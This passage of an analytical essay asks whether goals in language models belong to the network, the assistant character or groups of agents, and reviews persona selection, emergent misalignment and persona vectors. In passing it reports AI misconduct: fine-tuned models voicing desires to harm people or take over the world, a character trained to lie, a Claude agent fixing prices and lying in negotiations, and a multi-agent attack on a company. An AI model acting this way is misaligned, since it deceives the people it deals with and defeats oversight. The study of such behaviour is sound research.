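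An accurate model is equally useful for every goal. An agent that can fetch the coin or run to the right on request needs the same knowledge of the game, whichever it would do without being asked. An experimenter might recover the agent's model while it follows instructions, then use inverse planning to infer its goal from what it does without instructions. But this works only if the agent pursues the goals it is instructed to pursue, and that assumption about its goals also needs testing.

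## Language models: the network, the character or the group of agents

A user can ask a language model to play a shopkeeper who tries to make a profit in one conversation and a shopkeeper who gives everything away in the next, and the model may play both well. The weights are the same in both conversations, but the two characters have opposite goals. Anyone who asks what goals a language model has therefore first has to decide what the goals would belong to, such as the network or the character.

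In pre-training, developers train a network to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the answers they prefer. Others then add tools, stored notes and further agents. Goals might therefore belong to the network from the first stage, the assistant character from the second, or the group of agents from the third.

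| Bearer | Possible goal | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | Accurate prediction of text | It continues any document as the likely author would, whatever the outcome |
| Post-trained network | One set of preferences for all contexts | The same preferences appear in every character and outside conversations |
| Character | The goals of one persona | Behaviour fits one personality, and changes if the context changes the persona |
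| Character with tools and memory | The goals of that persona over a long task | It tries other means when one fails, and resumes work from its notes |
| Group of agents | A result for the group | Members divide the work and take over from one another |

Perhaps none of the three, the network, the character or the group of agents, has a goal. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name bibliotechnism for the view that language models transmit information as photocopiers and printing presses do. One objection is that models write new text. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new text can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. They think the view has more trouble with cases in which a model's text refers to something in a new way.

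### The training objective and the network's goal

Pre-training adjusts the weights to minimise the code length of the training text, but it doesn't follow that the finished network chooses its outputs to minimise code length. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where an agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal.

Two hypotheses about the network show the difference. One is that it gives accurate probabilities for whatever text it receives. The other is that it wants text to be predictable. In pre-training the text is fixed, so the two hypotheses predict the same outputs. When the network generates text, however, each output becomes part of what it has to predict next. A network that wanted predictability would steer towards monotonous text, such as one word repeated for ever, which costs almost no bits. (A weak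 model may also repeat itself by mistake, so repetition alone would not settle the question.)

Pre-trained networks can write about people with conflicting plans. Marks and colleagues gave one the start of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. In the network's continuation, David put his own ambitions first and wrote her a lukewarm reference. Knowing what David wants helps predict this continuation. At the level of the network, however, the descriptions "it wants to predict text accurately" and "it outputs the probability of each continuation" predict its output equally well, so attributing a goal to the network adds nothing.

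### Simulators and role play

The essay "Simulators", published in 2022 under the name janus, describes the network as simulating characters without sharing their goals. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* applies this to ChatGPT. If developers punish a network for simulating bad characters, it starts simulating good ones. After post-training it is still only simulating, but it simulates just one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

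*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a formal version. It models the production of text in three steps: a population supplies an author with beliefs B and desires D, the author forms an intention, and the intention leads to an utterance. A network that predicts such text well has to average over possible authors:

P(text | context) = Σ P(text | B, D, context) × P(B, D | context),

where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs and desires. The network starts with no commitment to any of these combinations. The context makes some of them more probable, and the text then reads as if one author had written it.

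The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a related account in 2023. According to the summary in *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026), the model maintains many possible characters rather than playing a single one, and fewer remain possible as the conversation adds constraints.

An experimenter can test this by restarting a model several times from the same point. Suppose that after some prompt the model is equally likely to play either of two shopkeepers, one who grants 90% of discount requests and one who grants 10%, and that it plays the same one for the rest of the conversation. A rival hypothesis is that it plays a single undecided shopkeeper who grants 50%. Under both hypotheses, the first request has an even chance of being granted. Over ten requests, however, the shopkeeper grants eight or more in 46% of runs under the first hypothesis and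 in 5% under the second. If restarts always showed the same commitments on matters the prompt left open, that would count against the idea of many characters.

If the strict simulator view is right and the network only simulates characters and authors, a preference should appear only in text where one of them would have it. Finding the same preference in every kind of text, including text by authors who would not share it, would count against this view.

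### One agent for each conversation

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein compares them to tectonic plates, which exist because they help explain the geological data. He calls this view objective interpretationism. It allows a mental state to be real without a structured representation inside the network. Goldstein thinks talk of role play often comes from a misguided search for one set of desires for the whole model. He proposes instead to treat each conversation, roughly, as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

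Suppose it takes 20 bits to state a goal, and an observer has records of 1,000 conversations with a language model. Stating one goal for the whole model takes 20 bits, while stating a separate goal for each conversation takes 20,000. The separate goals are worth stating only if they save about 20 bits per conversation in predicting what the model writes. The observer could instead use a shared list of eight characters, each with its own goal. The list takes 160 bits, and picking a character takes 3 bits per conversation, for a total of 3,160. If the opening instructions already show which character will appear, the observer no longer needs those 3 bits per conversation.

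There is anecdotal evidence that separate conversations share a list of desires. Some users came to believe that they had awakened a hidden self in a chatbot, and *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) reports that this self was often called Nova. If unconnected conversations keep producing the same character, treating each as an unrelated agent uses more bits than necessary. The evidence against Goldstein and Lederman's way of counting agents would be stronger if one set of desires predicted all conversations equally well.

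The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is a lasting character that could have desires. One step of a conversation may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the written record connects them. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, where a full transcript of earlier appointments does not make the new doctor the same person as the old one.

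Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a model are functional duplicates, unlike two doctors. The copies have the same weights and tendencies, so the same text leads to the same probabilities wherever it is processed. Knowing the name of the data centre therefore saves no bits when predicting the conversation. Keeling and Street acknowledge that this reply doesn't cover a service that sends some questions to a smaller model.

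Their main argument is that a user and a model create the character together, and that it was never inside the network. They compare this to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which a player called Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who snaps at bards. The other players predict what the Queen will do from the Queen's temper, not Roberta's. They argue that the user and the model likewise predict each other by attributing mental states. They conclude that the character is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because any compressed account of the conversation that supports accurate and manageable predictions has to include it.

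As with the chess player in the Game of Life, much of the saving is in calculation rather than in bits. The argument also counts the user as part of the bearer, which fits a long chat better than a coding agent that works alone for hours. If such an agent's personality stays the same with no user present, the user cannot be an essential part of the bearer.

### Persona selection and its rivals

Marks and colleagues accept that post-trained models mostly simulate. They claim that the network learns to model many personas in pre-training, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the Assistant, they ask what sort of character would give the response in the example, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

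Odd behaviour by assistants sometimes fits this account well. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A network that models the shopkeeper partly on human shopkeepers might well produce this claim, which neither the goal of making a profit nor the aim of being accurate predicts.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything, and they describe several views of where else goals might be. The observations in the last column follow from these views but are not taken from the post.

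| View | Where the goals are | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in characters, which the network runs like a simulation | Goals that appear whichever character is speaking |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses the character | The choice of character does not follow what training rewarded |
| Actor | In another human-like character that plays the Assistant | The Assistant's traits predict behaviour equally well when the two would disagree |
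| Masked shoggoth | In the network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | No coherent goal appears when the network stops playing the Assistant |

On the router view, a goal can fit the whole system but none of its characters. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, until it finds one that holds their attention. Even if none of the characters cared about engagement, we could predict the switches by treating the whole system as maximising engagement.

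Deception can arise in a similar way. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Either way it gives the same denial, but only in the first case does a character deceive anyone. An observer could distinguish the two cases by asking about the Olympics and an event from 2022 in the same question, because a lying Alice would answer the second part and Bob would not know.

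The masked shoggoth is the extreme form of the view that training gives the network goals of its own. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, with no human examples, play chess and Go at a superhuman level. This is one argument for taking such views seriously, because the networks' goal-directed behaviour must have come from training rather than from a character. Marks and colleagues expect post-training of language models to reuse characters instead, because characters already provide a flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour. They add that much more post-training could weaken this argument.

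Some outputs fit neither a character nor a goal. A model asked to repeat a word many times may eventually drift into text that resembles its training data. Certain strings of near-gibberish, which researchers find by optimisation, make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to faults in how the network renders the character, as an intoxicated author might write a character badly. That is plausible, but an observer who calls every exception a fault still needs bits to record the exceptions. If there are enough of them, a description of the network's mechanisms will be shorter than a description of the character plus its exceptions.

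### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence for persona selection comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit changes its behaviour in unrelated situations. In experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025), which Marks and colleagues review, a model trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. In a similar experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states. Persona selection can explain these links between unrelated subjects, because a person who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious, and a person who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

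Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could have such a large effect. In an invented example, the network initially assigns a probability of 98% to the Assistant being careful, 1.9% to it being careless and 0.1% to it being malicious. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the careful character writes it 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 90%.

| Insecure examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
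|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 46% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 17% | 83% |

If the user asks for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security, all three characters might write it with probability 0.9. The examples then provide no evidence about the character, so the percentages don't change. Something similar happened when two groups of researchers reworded the requests in the training data to ask explicitly for insecure code. The broad misalignment disappeared, even though the code was essentially the same.

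A description of the network without characters, such as "training on harmful outputs makes all outputs more harmful", predicts that training on insecure code will have broad effects. It doesn't predict that changing the request will remove those effects, and it doesn't apply to the bird names. An observer would have to add a rule for each of these results, whereas the idea of inferring a character covers all three. In this case, the character gives the shortest account of what the model does after training.

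The changed weights make the malicious character appear in new conversations. The policy therefore has a tendency to produce that character, but the desire to harm people is best attributed to the character. This attribution would be wrong if the same desire also guided the text written for other, harmless characters.

The calculation treats training as Bayesian updating on evidence about an author. Marks and colleagues consider that too strong if taken literally. Researchers have found features that appear only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

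### Features that track a character

If training changes the character, the network's activations should contain some sign of the change. Researchers look for one with sparse autoencoders, which break the activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Wang and colleagues (2025) used them on copies of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, and found several features that were more active in these copies. The one that controlled the misalignment most strongly was a feature they called the toxic persona feature. Raising it increased the misaligned behaviour, and lowering it suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

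Other experiments work with persona vectors, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. To steer a model, an experimenter replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the vector for a trait and α sets the strength and direction of the change. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that such vectors cause the matching behaviour, and that prompts and training data can both shift a model along them. The vector for "evil" could be broken down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Anthropic's *persona vectors* gives a practical reason to study these patterns. Models sometimes change character unexpectedly, and developers do not understand the sources of character well enough to prevent it.

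*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, describes a direction in the activations that separates the default character, the Assistant, from other personas. The Assistant lies at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. The same direction exists before post-training. When steered away from the Assistant, models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. Google's Gemma mostly adopted a mystical, theatrical voice and often gave itself software-like or mystical names. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant without steering.

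These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation between an activation and a tone. They support a coarse description in which one number, the position along a vector, stands for thousands of activations and predicts behaviour in many contexts. Someone describing the network can use the same number and say that training raised a feature that makes harmful outputs more likely. The two descriptions then make the same predictions about steering. Describing the character is more useful for predicting which situations will raise the feature, but the network description is better for working out how to change it.

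None of this identifies a utility function. Two equally malicious characters may want different things, so knowing a trait narrows down the possible goals but doesn't settle which one a character has. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* criticises attempts to classify an internal state as a belief, desire or intention by checking whether it plays the role that common-sense psychology assigns to such states, and argues that interpretability research also needs evidence from behaviour. The search for features may also be biased, because, as Marks and colleagues point out, features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret. If so, the known features would make the network look more like a collection of characters than it is.

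### A coin that favours the Assistant

An experiment by Marks and colleagues tests whether the post-trained network shows preferences when the Assistant is not speaking. In the text, a user says a coin toss will decide the Assistant's next task. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%.

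The full test had 50 versions. It paired each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked, and used each pair twice, with the sides of the coin swapped. The post-trained model gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcome it preferred, while the pre-trained network underneath it typically gave each side about 50%.

The goal of predicting accurately is therefore a poor explanation of the post-trained model's behavior in this setting. If we ignore other continuations, the model gave heads a probability of 0.989 and tails 0.011. Encoding fair coin tosses with these probabilities takes an average of 3.2 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the pre-trained network. A preference for the harmless task predicts the continuations much better. Under the soft-optimal rule, odds of 88 to 1 correspond to a utility difference of ln 88 = 4.5 at β = 1.

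It is less clear whose preference this is. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations.

- The network has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's.
- The network has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.
- The Assistant's traits have leaked into other text, including the user's words.

A fourth possibility is a mechanism with no preference about tasks, such as a filter that makes any continuation leading towards serious harm less likely. An experimenter could test for this by making both tasks harmless but one tedious, since a harm filter would then leave the coin fair. To separate leakage from a preference of the network, the experimenter could move the coin toss into text that is less and less like a conversation with an assistant, such as a match report or a novel. Leakage should weaken as the resemblance decreases, but a preference of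 the network should not.

The evidence on how language models behave outside conversations is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a pre-trained network might. It did not try to help anyone or pursue any other visible aim. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue instructions for making a biological weapon, also outside a dialogue, it always changed the subject. Together these results count against the view that the network is a pure predictor, and also against the view that it pursues a rich set of goals in every context.

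### Consistent choices and idle preferences

Researchers also ask models directly which of two outcomes they prefer, such as saving different numbers of lives or enacting different policies. If the answers are consistent, a single ranking can replace them. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so recording each answer separately takes 45 bits. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so specifying one ranking takes 21.8 bits. For a perfectly consistent model, the ranking therefore saves about 23 bits. If a model answered at random, on average a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

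A ranking that compresses the answers could belong to the network or to a character it plays, so the experimenter should repeat the questions with the model in different characters. If five characters give five unrelated rankings, stating them takes 109 bits, and the preferences belong to the characters. If all five give the same ranking, stating it takes only 21.8 bits, and the preferences are better assigned to the post-trained network. If the rankings are similar but not identical, the network might supply a common ranking that each character changes in a few places. The experimenter can also reword the questions and swap the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first option has no preference about outcomes, and Ward notes that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt.

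Even a ranking that passes all these checks may predict only what the model says. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models work harder when better work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. Output quality changed when the experimenters urged the models to make an effort, gave them a role to play or included signs that the task was harmful, but not when the models had a chance to achieve their stated preferences. The study concludes that pairwise choices are not evidence of values that motivate behaviour.

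This result counts against attributing those preferences to the network as a goal. It also counts against attributing them to the character, unless the character's stated values make no difference to how hard it works. The result does not rule out a goal that nobody asked about. A model that responds to exhortations and roles might be described as wanting to do what the prompt calls for, which predicts both the changes in quality and the lack of them. But that description risks being empty unless the observer can say in advance what a given prompt calls for.

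### Tools, notes and long tasks

Giving a character tools and memory makes its goals easier to test, because it can then fail at something and try another way. Ward considers a system an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. He finds the evidence about language models inconclusive, but notes that further reinforcement learning and access to tools allow them to pursue goals for longer.

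In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The goal of making a profit predicts these actions far better than it predicted Claudius's discounts. The goals of doing what the operator asked and of scoring well in a simulation predict them equally well. Changing the instructions halfway through would distinguish the first two goals, since only an agent that wanted profit for its own sake would keep pursuing it.

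When an agent has a memory, we must also decide whether to count it as part of the system that has the goal. Suppose two agents run on the same weights but keep notes describing different plans, and an experimenter swaps the notes. If each agent takes up the other's plan, the goal was in the notes, and a description of the weights alone will miss it. If both agents return to the same behaviour whatever the notes contain, the weights are the better place to look. In many real cases, the notes will presumably determine the task and the weights will determine how the agent goes about it.

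### Seven hundred of twelve hundred agents

When many such agents can exchange messages, a goal may describe the group better than it describes the members. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an attack that AI agents had made on the company Hugging Face in July. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and investigators had to infer a motive from the agents' records.

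The number of agents that took part is not enough to establish that the group had a goal. If each agent joined independently with probability 700/1,200, recording who took part takes about 1,176 bits. Assuming that the group wanted to attack does not shorten this record, because it does not help predict which 700 agents would join. Similar behaviour does not imply a common purpose either. Copies of one network often do similar things in similar situations, just as shopkeepers may all refuse discounts on busy days without consulting one another. A single individual goal, stated once and shared by every copy, may describe their behaviour as briefly as a group goal would.

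A group goal saves bits when the members' actions fit together. Suppose each of 100 pairs of agents has two jobs to do. If each agent picks a job at random, recording their choices takes 200 bits. If the two agents in a pair choose different jobs 90% of the time, the second choice takes only 0.47 bits on average once the first is known, and the total falls to 147 bits.

Individual goals can explain this pattern as well, provided that each agent wants both jobs done and can see what its partner has chosen. The two accounts differ in what they predict after an intervention:

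1. Block the messages. If the agents still act as before, their similarity came from their shared weights or instructions, and individual goals are enough.
2. Remove some members. A group goal predicts that others will take over the missing jobs, including agents that had no reason of their own to do them.
3. Offer one agent a result that is good by its own measure but bad for the group. An agent with its own goal should take it, and the group description should then fail for that agent.

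A group can also pass these tests because of how someone organised it. For example, Seymour Cash's veto could protect profits even if Claudius would still grant discounts on its own.

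## When several levels fit the same system

With Seymour Cash's veto in place, an observer can say that Claudius wants to please customers and that the pair wants profit. Both claims shorten the record of what happens in the shop, although they name conflicting goals. So compression and prediction rule out many descriptions, but in general neither singles out one level. When several descriptions remain, the observer can check which of four situations applies.

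| Situation | How it shows | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions are compatible | They concern different bearers, and the fine description implies the coarse predictions | Both, each with its bearer |
| An available experiment would separate them | They predict different actions in a situation the observer can create | A tie, and the experiment that would break it |
| No experiment would separate them | A proof shows that they give the same probabilities for every possible input | Whatever the survivors agree on |
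| The winner depends on the observer | The shortest usable description changes with the length of the record or the time for calculation | The point at which it changes |

### Opposite goals in one shop

Suppose Claudius would grant sixteen of twenty requests, and Seymour Cash blocks thirteen of those sixteen. The fine description gives each request a 0.8 × 3/16 = 0.15 chance of ending in a discount. The coarse description, in which the pair wants profit, gives the same 0.15 at β = 1.73. The two descriptions don't conflict, because they give the same probability that a discount reaches a customer. They would conflict if somebody attributed both goals to the pair.

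Compatible descriptions are not always interchangeable. If someone switches Seymour Cash off, the fine description predicts that discounts will return to 80%, while the coarse one has no variable for whether Seymour Cash is running. Likewise, the coarse description of the actor-critic system cannot represent tampering with the critic.

### Ties that an experiment can break

Claudius might want profit, or it might want the approval of owners who judge it by profit alone. The two goals predict the same decisions as long as the owners keep to that standard. An experimenter could have the owners announce that for the next month they will care only about full shelves. If an approval-seeker would then buy extra stock on 90% of days and a profit-seeker on 10%, each day would yield 2.54 bits of evidence on average. If a change of description language could shift the comparison by 50 bits, about twenty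 days of evidence would outweigh it.

Until someone runs the experiment, the tie reflects only the situations Claudius has faced and is not evidence that the two goals are equivalent.

### Ties that no experiment can break

Some permanent ties are harmless, such as the one between a utility function and the same function doubled with β halved. A tie does matter when the tied descriptions assign opposite goals, as with a profit-seeker and a loss-seeker whose planner picks the worst actions for its goal.

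McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer already knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, so further tests could add nothing. Many combinations of goal and belief still fit its behaviour. Because only the first success matters in their framework, they can also take any attribution and construct a second one that fits equally well. The second describes an environment that behaves identically, except that nothing after the first success counts as another success. Each policy has the same chance of success in both environments, so the same policies are optimal in both.

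The two attributions can involve very different beliefs. The agent that cannot tell whether it is in environment X or Y gives X a probability of 0.9 under the twin attribution and 0 under the original one.

Further assumptions would remove some of these rivals. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually takes the environment as known. Researchers who use the free energy principle, a theory that attributes beliefs to brains and many other physical systems, tend to look for a single belief state that relates to the system's actual or typical environment. Either approach would rule out the contrived belief that any departure from the system's usual behaviour is fatal. But an observer who assumes the system's beliefs are accurate will misread a system that is mistaken, such as an agent that takes a detour because it wrongly thinks a passage is closed.

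Evidence from inside the system might help where behaviour cannot. If an experimenter could read the probability of X from an agent's activations, a value near 0.9 would favour the twin.

### A winner that changes after 1,533 steps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mechanical model of some system takes 500 bits to state and leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about each action. A goal model takes 40 bits and leaves 0.5. After n steps, their total lengths are

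mechanical: 500 + 0.2n,

goal: 40 + 0.5n.

The two are equal at n = 460 / 0.3, or about 1,533 steps. The table also includes a chance model, which needs 1 bit for each action and no bits to state.

| Steps | Chance | Goal | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 510 |
| 500 | 500 | 290 | 600 |
| 1,533 | 1,533 | 806.5 | 806.6 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,540 | 1,500 |

After 1,000 steps, the total description is 160 bits shorter with the goal model than with the mechanical model, so a simplicity prior favours the goal model by enormous odds. But the mechanical model already encodes the actions in 300 fewer bits. The goal model leads only because it takes fewer bits to state, so an observer should report the bits needed to state each model separately from the bits needed to encode the actions.

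The crossover moves when the costs change.

| Change | Mechanical model is shorter after |
|---|---|
| None | 1,533 steps |
| Another language adds 100 bits to the goal model | 1,200 steps |
| The mechanical model takes 2,000 bits to state | 6,533 steps |
| The mechanical model leaves 0.4 bits a step | 4,600 steps |
| A refined goal takes 140 bits and leaves 0.25 bits a step | 7,200 steps |
| The mechanical model leaves 0.5 bits a step | Never |

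Chance also affects when one model overtakes the other. If the difference between the two models' code lengths at each step has a standard deviation of 1 bit, and the steps are independent, the total difference after 1,533 steps has a standard deviation of about 39 bits. In an actual record, the change could easily come 130 steps earlier or later.

The choice of level also depends on the observer's computing power. Suppose the observer needs a prediction every second, and the mechanical model takes ten seconds to produce one. The observer can use it for one step in ten and the goal model for the rest, for an average of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47 bits a step. Stating both models takes 540 bits, so the combination needs fewer total bits than the goal model alone only after 16,667 steps. With a computer five times as fast, the observer can use the mechanical model for half the steps, and the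 combination needs fewer bits after 3,333. The goal model can also be the slower one, as when the goal is to win at Go.

A useful report would therefore give both models, the number of bits needed to state each one, the bits per step each leaves unexplained, the language used, any time limit, and the crossover point at which the mechanical model overtakes the goal model. It would also state that the goal model beats chance from 80 steps onwards, including after the crossover.

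When the mechanical model wins, it doesn't attribute a different goal to the system. The refined goal in the table is more of a problem because it becomes shorter than the original goal after 400 steps. From then on, the shortest goal-based description is one in which the system wants something else.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett accepted that two observers of the same data may both be right to tolerate different amounts of noise in exchange for a shorter description. His view fits the case of one observer with 500 steps of data and another with 5,000, who would use different models without either being wrong.

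Accepting both descriptions is less satisfactory when two observers with the same data attribute different goals to the same bearer. Suppose one goal predicts decisions about small orders perfectly but does no better than chance on large orders, and the other does the reverse. If half the orders are large, each goal leaves an average of 0.5 bits per decision unexplained. A combined description that uses each goal where it works leaves nothing unexplained. If stating it takes 50 bits more than stating either goal alone, it gives the shorter total description after 100 decisions. An observer should therefore check whether two imperfect patterns fail on different cases before accepting them as equally real, because combining them helps only if they do.

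Under the stricter standard of the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, a pattern is real only if some prediction requires it. In the break-even example, whether the goal meets this standard depends on who is predicting, because someone with plenty of time and data can do without the goal model, but someone who needs an answer every second cannot. The standard also has trouble with two goals that always predict the same actions, since either can be dropped as long as the other is available. Counting the two as one pattern avoids rejecting both, but then showing that the pattern is real doesn't settle which goal the system has.

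List argues that agency is real at its own level. Physicists take the success of explanations that use gravity as evidence that gravity exists, and he takes the need for intentional explanations as evidence that agency exists. A description of neurons may suit a medical treatment, but explaining why people vote as they do requires treating them as agents. The finer description does not make the coarser one incorrect.

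He tests whether an AI system controls its actions by asking whether explanations that cite low-level states are always better, meaning more accurate, more informative and more parsimonious. These qualities can conflict. After 5,000 steps, the mechanical model is more accurate, but the goal model still takes far fewer bits to state, so the test needs some way to weigh accuracy against parsimony.

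Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. A realist could similarly be confident that a system is an agent but have no way to choose between two accounts of its goal.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* defines a reference frame as the four choices behind any judgment about agency, and it supports its claim about each choice with examples.

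- A person wielding a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it. The boundary of a learning agent may include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers, and which policy is optimal can depend on that choice.
- A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its movement, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not. Telling such cases apart in a causal model depends on the choice of variables.
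- A rock may have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dismissing this goal as meaningless requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- A fixed policy adapts to its inputs if any change of output counts as adaptation. It does not adapt if only a change in the policy counts.

The boundary example is the least surprising, since changing the boundary changes which system we are talking about. The paper anticipates this reply and also bases its argument on the other three choices.

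A stronger reply is that a verdict can depend on the choice of frame without that choice being arbitrary. The paper suggests that observers might select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. The rock's goal does badly by that standard, because it takes longer to state than "stays where it is" and adds no predictions. The information-processing requirement in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* could also exclude the rock, but it would not settle which of two goals to attribute to a system that meets it.

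The paper describes its argument as philosophical and leaves a formal definition of frames for later work. That definition would be most useful if it included a rule for converting verdicts from one frame to another, as physicists convert velocities. In the shop, the rule is simple, since multiplying Claudius's rate of grants by the share that survives the veto gives the rate for the pair. Without such a rule, two observers with different frames may be unable to tell whether they disagree.

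### Variables that two observers must share

Observers who predict equally well might end up with the same variables. Causal states are unique, but only once the observer has chosen what to record. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for a similar guarantee for latent variables, which are variables included in a model to explain what an observer measures.

Two observers, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable satisfies mediation, meaning the two sets are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning either set alone is enough to work out its value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any reasonably large chunk of the gas reveals it and chunks that are far apart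 are nearly independent once it is known.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable then determines Alice's. Bob's variable must capture everything the two sets of observations share, and this includes the value of Alice's variable because each set reveals it. They also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of a translation only if each set alone determines her variable. This is because Bob could use either set as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation.

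The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

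The same calculation works for a language model's characters. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to contain a shopkeeper who grants 90% of requests or one who grants 10%. Ten decisions leave only 0.003 bits of uncertainty about which shopkeeper it is, so the shopkeeper's type is nearly a natural latent over two batches of ten. A single decision leaves 0.47 bits. For two single decisions, the guarantee allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a 1-bit variable, which makes it almost useless. The result therefore depends on how the observers divide the data, and the theorem assumes that they agree on a division.

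Two sets of observations often have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the sets are independent given some quantity that each set determines on its own.

These theorems are about variables, not goals. Alice's and Bob's variables can match exactly even when only Alice attributes goals. For example, she may say that one type of shopkeeper wants to please and the other wants profit, while Bob says that one type grants nine requests in ten and the other grants one in ten.

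A natural latent can leave out the distinction that a goal attribution needs. In the three-state shop, the current state and the state ten decisions later both show whether the vending machine is in service. If Claudius reverses its previous decision with probability 0.7, its current decision gives less than a millionth of a bit of information about the one ten decisions later. The natural latent between these two times is therefore whether the machine is in service, which leaves out whether Claudius grants or refuses.

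### Sorting information as well as compressing it

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of a shop or a city needs many. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers models with many latent variables, each contributing to some of the observations. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. *Condensation and relevance* explains the name by contrasting condensation with compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question requires only a few of them.

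An invented example shows why total length is not enough. A shop keeps logs of its sales, messages and deliveries. Each log contains two bits of its own and one bit, shared by all three, that records whether the day was busy, so together the logs contain 7 distinct bits.

| How the shop stores the logs | Total bits | Bits to read for the message log |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 7 | 7 |
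| The sales log in full, then whatever the others add | 7 | 5 |
| The shared bit, then each log's own two bits | 7 | 3 |

All three arrangements compress equally well. Condensation scores every selection of logs by comparing how many bits one has to read with how many bits the selection contains. Only the last arrangement gets a perfect score for every selection, and it is also the only one with "busy day" as a separate concept.

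*Elementary condensation* gives the central claim as follows: any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on its concepts. *Research directions in condensation* calls the underlying result the objectivity theorem. Two models with perfect scores agree exactly, but the agreement covers each piece taken together with all the more widely shared pieces above it, not each piece alone. Perfect scores also require each log on its own to reveal every piece that contributes to it. If the sales log only hinted at whether the day was busy, the scores would be imperfect and the agreement approximate.

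Condensation could therefore settle some disputes about levels when their code lengths are equal. It gives a reason to include "busy day" as a variable in a model, but not to say that anyone in the shop wants busy days.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

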